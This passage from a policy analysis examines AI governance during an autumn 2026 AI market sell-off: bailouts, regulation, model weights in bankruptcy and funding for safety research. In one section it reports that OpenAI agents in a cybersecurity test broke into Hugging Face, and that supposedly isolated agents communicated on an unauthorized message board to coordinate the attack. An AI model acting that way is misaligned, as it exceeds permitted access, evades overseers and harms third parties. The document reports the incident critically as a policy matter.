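The resolution is also an early attempt to assign blame. Waters compared the AI boom with the reckless banking before the 2008 financial crisis, and the sponsors criticized regulators for failing to examine how AI companies finance themselves. If AI losses grow, the parties could disagree about the cause, as their voters did after FTX failed.

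### Data-center limits and looser rules

Limits on data centers do not fit any of the four outcomes well. They can slow AI development by restricting the supply of computing power, but voters mostly want lower electricity bills and less disruption near their homes. Croucher cites research from the Centre for Economic Policy Research that found data centers raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. A company blocked in one county can build in another, and the limits do not require it to test its models.

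These votes took place two days before the first steep fall, and campaigners had to organize them months earlier, so they were a response to the boom, not the sell-off. They show that voters will support restrictions on AI companies when they see the cost on a monthly bill. Few voters could observe a dangerous capability in a frontier model so directly.

The most important recent loosening of AI rules, a European Union amendment called the Digital Omnibus, also happened during the boom. It took effect on July 27, more than two months before the record. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. But it also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

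In the United States, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. That order and the European Union's delay of the duties both fit the boom phase of Dagher's regulatory cycle, so neither is a deregulatory backlash. If the European Union delayed the duties again in 2027 to help companies recover from their losses, that would be a much better example of such a backlash.

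### Other reasons for new AI laws

A safety failure had already put AI on the political agenda in July. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On November 16, the first day of the worst week for AI shares, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses OpenAI of having inadequate safeguards. California could have made the same complaint if AI shares had been rising, although the timing makes the lawsuit look like a reaction to the crash. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions against other people also fits the break-in much better than it fits the fall in share prices.

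Cyberattacks by people using AI have added to the pressure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, though it judged the attacks to be faster and cheaper, not of a new kind. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The change of control in Congress is an even larger complication. Democrats won both houses by wide margins on November 3 and take over in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

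According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes in these elections outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favor safety rules did well. But people also had more immediate economic complaints, including high inflation and the fuel prices that followed the war with Iran, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted strict AI laws. Members of Congress may now be less afraid of the industry's money, though.

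A strong AI law in 2027 would follow the sell-off, but the November election would have provided the votes to pass it. The law would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Governments usually lose votes after a financial crisis, but the president's party lost Congress before most of the fall in share prices.

It is hard to name a major AI measure from these two months that clearly depended on investors losing money. Governments had already adopted the state laws, the White House accord and the European delay before the steep falls in AI shares, and the bailout resolution also came before them. Even if shares had kept rising, California would probably have sued OpenAI, and some version of the safety bills would probably be before Congress.

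### How much two months can show

Two months is very little time for a legislature to respond to a crash. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more than two years after the dot-com peak, and the Dodd-Frank Act almost two years after the worst of the 2008 crisis. In May 2000, two months after the dot-com peak, the Nasdaq had already fallen by about a third, but Enron still looked like a great success, so an observer could not have predicted a law on auditors.

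Bills to regulate frontier models existed before any AI company had needed a rescue, so one of Kingdon's conditions for a policy window, a ready proposal, was already met. Opponents of a bailout had also organized. This preparation makes it more likely that safety rules will be part of the response if the losses become serious.

It is too early to say whether falling shares help or hurt the case for safety rules. The market would clearly be influencing the debate if supporters of a new AI regulator began to talk mainly about lost retirement savings, or if opponents began to say the industry was too weak to bear the cost of testing. A larger fall in share prices could also bring voters who have paid little attention to AI into the debate.

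An accounting scandal might matter more than another 10 percent fall. If a major AI company turned out to have hidden guarantees or exaggerated its revenue, Congress would have a specific practice to ban, as it did after WorldCom. On December 4 the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, but a late filing is not evidence of fraud, and Huang's brief departure could easily have disrupted the work.

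Comparisons with other countries can partly separate the market's effect from that of American politics. The Associated Press reported that Asian share indexes suffered the world's sharpest losses on December 4 because AI companies make up more of their value. Investors in South Korea and Japan lost money, but a change of control in the US Congress did not affect their own legislatures. If those countries tightened AI rules and cited the losses as the reason, the case for a market effect would be stronger. In Japan, however, a rise in data breaches could also have prompted tighter rules. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of them may have involved AI.

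## Proposed strategies for AI governance before and after a crash

Campaigners and researchers were planning for an AI crash well before the sell-off of autumn 2026. They disagree about whether a crash would make it easier or harder to restrict AI companies, and few of their plans address the risk of severe harm from AI.

### Ramzanali's program for Congress

Ramzanali wants Congress to debate a full set of reforms now, arguing that lawmakers act in a rush after a crisis and shelve any reform that takes time to work out. The main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act. Despite the act, the largest American banks are bigger than they were before 2008, and in 2023 the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, although the bank was not on the government's list of systemically important institutions. Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, reports Ramzanali's view that a crash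 would be a significant opportunity for reform.

The claim about haste is well supported. It fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows and Romano's evidence that crisis laws reuse older proposals. But Dodd-Frank also drew on ideas from before the crisis, and much of its weakening came after it passed.

The program itself is mostly about finance, competition and work. Ramzanali does not draw the connections to severe harm in the last column below.

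| Proposal | Main provisions | Possible effect on severe harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Financing rules | Ban chip and cloud companies from buying shares in their AI customers, if such deals helped cause the crash; make companies disclose how they pay for data centers | None directly |
| Public cloud | Buy failed data centers cheaply and let researchers use them | Could give safety researchers more computing power |
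| Separation | Bar companies that develop AI models from owning data centers or designing chips | Independent cloud companies could act as a check on developers, but no rule would make them do so |
| Utility-style rules | Make developers treat customers equally; make cloud companies verify who their customers are | Identity checks could help catch misuse, but equal treatment could make it harder to restrict access to a dangerous model |
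| New regulator | Oversee privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets | Congress could later give it the power to test models |
| Help for workers | Raise unemployment benefits, create public jobs for displaced office workers and limit surveillance at work | None directly |

Ramzanali mentions catastrophic misuse once, in the conclusion, which lists terrorists using AI to design biological weapons among other crises that deserve their own planning. Ramzanali otherwise leaves misuse out deliberately, because the paper is about overinvestment. But Congress could adopt the whole program and still leave developers free to release a model without testing it.

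Some of the proposals also look hard to carry out. Separation would force Alphabet to sell Google Cloud and Microsoft to spin off Azure, its cloud business. In the precedent Ramzanali cites, the Justice Department sued to break up IBM in 1969 but dropped the case 13 years later, after a change of government. The pressure did lead IBM to sell its software separately from its machines.

Delays could leave the public cloud with aging chips. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, expects AI chips to stay productive for two or three years, or perhaps five or six. A bankruptcy court could take a year to sell a data center, and Congress could take another to find the money. The building and its power connection would keep their value longer.

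### Scherer's case against bailouts

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer urges policymakers to prepare to refuse bailouts for technology companies. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026) records the reasoning. Governments rescued banks in 2008 because an economy seizes up when banks stop lending. Technology companies neither hold the deposits people use to pay bills nor lend small businesses money for payroll, so a failed one can go through Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that holds off creditors while a company reorganizes or sells its assets. Scherer thinks this applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, and even Nvidia and Alphabet.

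The argument is convincing for the developers but weaker for their lenders. Scherer accepts that failures among private credit funds could easily spread to the whole financial system, and for that case suggests "speed bankruptcy", an idea that economist Joseph Stiglitz and others have supported. Shareholders would lose everything overnight and bondholders would become the new owners, so the institution could keep operating without public money.

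Scherer also warns about covert bailouts, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. In these, the government bends its usual rules, for example by letting a dominant company buy a struggling rival, instead of openly rescuing an industry as it did in 2008. Scherer's example is the US airline industry, where mergers left passengers with fewer choices and worse service. By this standard, letting a hyperscaler take over a failing AI developer would be a bailout even if taxpayers paid nothing.

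AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* uses "bailout" more broadly still, counting tax credits for data centers and faster government adoption of AI as parts of a bailout that has already begun. These subsidies may be bad policy, but they mostly go to companies that aren't failing. If campaigners call them all bailouts, a promise not to bail anyone out will be hard to interpret in an emergency.

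New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes a standing rule that would automatically nationalize systemically important institutions when they fail and turn them into public utilities. If Scherer is right that no technology company is systemically important, the rule would not cover AI developers unless Congress wrote the definition to include them.

Scherer's plans omit catastrophic risk because Scherer doesn't believe in it. Scherer argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that language models predict plausible text without any grasp of truth, and that AI agents repeat and amplify their errors. Scherer therefore considers fears of mass job loss and of extinction equally speculative, and argues that politicians who repeat them are helping the industry sell its product.

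Evidence from 2026 weighs heavily against this premise. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real paid freelance work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could also plainly do more than make errors. Scherer's case against bailouts still holds, because it depends on what banks do for the economy, not on how well AI works. But Scherer would leave the government with no plan for a developer that went bankrupt while holding a dangerous model.

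### Leicht's advice to stay quiet

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a bust would be bad for safety policy. He wrote *Bubble Politics* soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when policymakers were asking whether the model was a flop.

The argument begins with the claim that investors could lose money even if AI keeps improving, because many AI investments are bets on futures that cannot all happen. For example, investors have paid both for a future in which a few countries run AI for the whole world and for one in which each country builds its own data centers. Likewise, model developers and the companies that build products on their models can't both capture most of the revenue. When some of these bets fail, nervous investors could sell the rest, and the public would conclude that the AI bubble had burst.

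Leicht expects people who work on AI policy to then lose credibility, because they have built their reputations on predicting faster progress than others expected. The government's support for the industry would lose credibility too. Rules against catastrophic risks would lose support, since the case for them often assumes rapid progress, and populists could dismiss expert warnings and promise their own crackdown. Leicht advises people with a record of bold forecasts to do nothing, keep out of sight and return when interest recovers. Explaining that they never ruled out a bust would only remind people of those forecasts.

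All of this depends on politicians taking financial losses as proof that the technology has failed. That was a reasonable fear in 2025, a year dominated by talk of an AI slowdown, according to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*. Politicians are much less likely to draw that conclusion now. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics and become far better at paid office work, and the usual explanations for the autumn sell-off do not depend on progress having stopped.

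NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) blamed the November 5 market fall on fear of regulation, and Croucher called the losses later that month a verdict on how companies finance AI. Pandey's *AI's four colliding crises* (2026) described safety scares, political setbacks, financial trouble and leadership scandals arriving together. A politician who accepted any of these accounts could still believe that AI is powerful and dangerous.

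The premise could become plausible again, though. Most voters don't follow benchmarks, and writers such as Scherer are ready to tell them that the technology never worked. If a deeper crash came after a year without visible progress, Leicht's original forecast would probably be right.

Leicht's prediction about populism has held up better. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* introduced a conversation with Leicht about why even a little AI-caused unemployment could upend national politics. Voters would then be angry because AI worked, and advocates who had kept quiet would have left the response to others.

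If Kingdon is right about policy windows, advocates who stay silent may miss their chance to change policy. But Leicht's advice applies only to people whose credibility depends on bold forecasts. Auditors, security experts and officials who have investigated real incidents have made no such predictions, so they could argue for safety rules during a bust with less risk of embarrassment.

### A crash as an opening for limits

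Some people who fear AI catastrophe hope to take advantage of a crash. Remmelt (2025) calls preparing for one "our best bet" in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with AI safety researchers. Remmelt argues that companies short of money would struggle to fight restrictions, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be furious about the waste.

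Remmelt agrees with Leicht that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI during a slump, but disagrees that limiting AI depends on those warnings. Artists who object to companies copying their work and parents whose children are targets of fake nude images want restrictions no matter how capable AI becomes. Remmelt therefore proposes funding a movement outside the AI safety community, led by experienced organizers who could bring such groups together. Possible demands include liability for harmful products and limits on collecting data without permission.

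The companies' weakness might not last. One reply to *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* points out that developers can cut spending on training quickly, while the data centers already built would have spare capacity and lower prices. A developer could keep selling its existing models cheaply and wait for investors to return. Remmelt called this a solid point and worried that researchers with cheap computing and no pressure to ship products might invent more efficient kinds of AI. In other replies, commenters expected larger companies to buy the failed ones and the American government to support its developers against China.

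Public anger might not last either. Crypto companies recovered their influence less than three years after FTX failed. A coalition might have a year or two to act, and would spend part of that time agreeing on what it wanted.

Remmelt considered preparing instead for a "warning shot", an accident or near-disaster that reveals how dangerous AI is. The objections were that nobody can predict one, that many people might die, and that the industry could win support for supposedly safer models afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the case against this option because it killed nobody and has already led to a lawsuit that directly addresses inadequate safeguards, which no law about wasted investment would do.

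### The case for looser rules

People who want looser AI rules after a bust can appeal to competition with China. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes a scenario in which American companies raise prices and turn to military contracts after a bust. Chinese developers, with state support and cheaper open models, could then win customers across the developing world. The comment predicts that Washington will keep putting innovation ahead of regulation, but it does not recommend weaker safety rules.

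Its scenario rested partly on the claim, now outdated, that language models had reached a plateau. Its point about price still holds, because many customers will choose a cheap model that is good enough. But looser safety rules would help American companies compete on price only if complying with those rules were a large part of their costs, and Remmelt puts computing alone at more than half of what the leading developers spend. Delay is a more serious concern, because a licensing system that held back a new model for six months could send customers to a foreign rival, whereas a duty to report incidents would not.

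The second argument is that a struggling economy cannot risk slowing AI down. Trump's adviser David Sacks came close to making it in late 2025. Scherer told The Capitol Forum that Sacks had posted that the economy depended on AI and could not risk a downturn. Scherer took the post as a hint at a bailout, but Sacks publicly ruled one out that autumn, and the post can equally be read as an argument against new rules.

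Whether weaker rules would revive the industry depends on why investors sold. Removing a testing requirement would change little if customers were not paying enough, but a promise of looser rules could lift share prices within a day if investors had sold because they feared regulation, as NPR reported they did on November 5.

Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, replies that loose rules help cause crashes. Sinha cites a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, who said that significant deregulation preceded the Depression, the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the 2008 crisis. Sinha also argues that rules on AI keep valuations from rising too far. The history matches Dagher's regulatory cycle, but it concerns rules for banks. Limits on borrowing would probably restrain an AI bubble much more than safety tests would.

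### What happens when a developer goes bankrupt

Neither Ramzanali nor Scherer discusses what would happen to a frontier model if its developer failed. The most sensitive asset would be the model's weights, the files of numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and train it to ignore its safeguards. In Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the company's managers usually stay in charge and can sell assets if the court approves. The court mainly wants to repay creditors, so the highest bidder normally wins.

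The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, even in a bankruptcy. When the American battery maker A123 Systems failed in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it, but an American firm bought the part with military contracts. Stakes in AI companies can also be sold in a bankruptcy. In 2024 the administrators of FTX sold most of its stake in Anthropic, and an investment company tied to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala bought more than half of the shares on offer. That sale did not include model weights. But reviewing foreign buyers would not stop a careless American company from buying the weights.

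A small buyer might also escape existing safety laws. New York's RAISE Act applies only above a revenue threshold, and a company that bought a powerful model but sold little could fall below it.

Bankruptcy law already has special rules for some sensitive property. When the genetic testing company 23andMe failed in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy. Congress created that role to protect personal data and could create a similar one for dangerous models. A buyer might have to show that it could protect the model's weights and agree to honor the seller's testing commitments. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a toxic waste site in violation of state laws protecting public health. A court might apply the same reasoning to model weights, but only if a law had already identified the hazard.

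Security could fail before any sale. A company running out of cash would have trouble keeping the engineers who guard its systems, and unpaid or angry employees are also a risk. Creditors have more reason to pay people who keep the product running than to pay researchers who look for dangers that might lower the sale price. Ramzanali expects hyperscalers to pause research spending after a crash, and safety research could easily be among the first cuts because it earns no revenue.

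Bankruptcy could also remove internal controls. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint the company's directors, and Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its board. Both arrangements depend on special rights attached to shares or ownership. If creditors took over and the court canceled the old shares, the foundation and the trust could lose their power. In a speed bankruptcy, this would happen overnight, before anyone had time to set up replacements.

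A sale to a hyperscaler would avoid several of these dangers, because the weights would go to a company with strong security and the money to keep safety staff. Scherer's aim of preventing monopoly therefore conflicts with the aim of keeping models secure. Ramzanali's separation rule would create the same conflict, since under it Microsoft could not own both OpenAI and Azure. A regulator that blocked such a purchase would need another safe buyer, or the authority to hold the weights itself.

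### Who pays for safety research

A crash could also cut the budgets of researchers outside AI companies who study AI risk. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), one of the largest funders of this work, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, helped create Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's foundation owned about a quarter of the company after a reorganization in 2025 and promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

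These fortunes depend on AI to different degrees. The OpenAI foundation's stake would lose nearly all its value if OpenAI failed, while Moskovitz's Facebook money would shrink only as far as Meta's shares fell. The overall exposure is unclear, because developers do not publish their full safety spending and many donors hold other assets. But developers and donors could easily cut safety funding at the same time.

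The FTX bankruptcy showed how quickly funding for AI safety can disappear. FTX's Future Fund had promised about $160 million in grants during 2022, many of them for AI safety, and its staff resigned within days of the exchange's collapse. Some recipients later had to return money, including the charity Effective Ventures, which agreed to pay back nearly $27 million.

Safety organizations can reduce this risk by holding enough cash to cover a year or two of spending and finding donors whose wealth does not come from technology. Government research bodies are less exposed to share prices, though a recession would strain their budgets too. Taking money from AI fortunes also makes it harder for safety organizations to form alliances. Remmelt thinks some activists will refuse to work with AI safety groups because those groups' researchers and funders have cooperated with the developers.

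### Comparing the strategies

Advocates of safety rules could combine parts of these plans. The effects below are judgments based on the arguments above and on past crises.

| Strategy | Effect on safety-oriented regulation | Effect on protectionism | Effect on nationalization | Effect on a deregulatory backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft laws early | Gives lawmakers a finished bill while attention lasts | Offers an alternative to limits on replacing workers | Can set security rules for a state-owned developer in advance | Puts the main duties in a statute, which is harder to undo than agency rules |
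| Attach safety conditions to rescues | Binds only the rescued company, unless Congress makes the terms general | Lets lawmakers add job protections to the same deal | Most useful here, since a government buying control can set terms | Leaves a later administration free to drop the conditions |
| Join populist coalitions | Adds votes, but partners may trade away testing rules | Makes it more likely | Makes it somewhat more likely if partners want public ownership | Delays it while anger lasts, but may provoke one later |
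| Build rules that do not rest on forecasts | Keeps the case for rules intact if AI disappoints | Can hold foreign and domestic models to one standard | Can apply to public and private owners alike | Removes the argument that the danger was hype |
| Wait | Protects reputations but leaves the drafting to others | Leaves populist demands unanswered | Leaves the terms of any takeover to others | Avoids provoking one, but leaves existing rules with fewer defenders |

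Rules that do not rely on forecasts would apply when a test or an incident showed a danger. For example, a law could require a developer to guard a model's weights more closely once tests showed that the model could help attackers break into a bank. The law would impose little burden if AI stopped improving, and would already be in force if AI kept improving. Such rules require good tests, run before companies use the models internally. Leicht similarly argues that a small bust could help by separating AI policy from the success of products, since some of the most serious risks come from models that developers use before releasing them.

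This approach works well with drafting laws early, because the drafts would remain useful whatever caused the crash. A bill drafted now could also cover the sale of model weights in bankruptcy, which a court would have to handle long before Congress could pass a new law.

Safety conditions on bailouts are harder to combine with a populist coalition. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence in government, argues that anything short of full opposition to bailouts would lead voters to blame both parties. An advocate who had joined a campaign against all bailouts could hardly help write the terms of one. Attaching the conditions to a bankruptcy sale would reduce this conflict, since no public money goes to the old owners.

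Some coalition-building has already begun. Scherer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and that both support a moratorium on building data centers. Their reasons partly differ, so lower electricity bills could satisfy many of Sanders's supporters without reducing Yudkowsky's fears. In *Threading the Needle*, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in March 2026. A narrower agreement would be safer for both sides. For example, unions and safety groups could jointly support protecting employees who report hidden dangers, without having to agree on how many jobs AI should replace.
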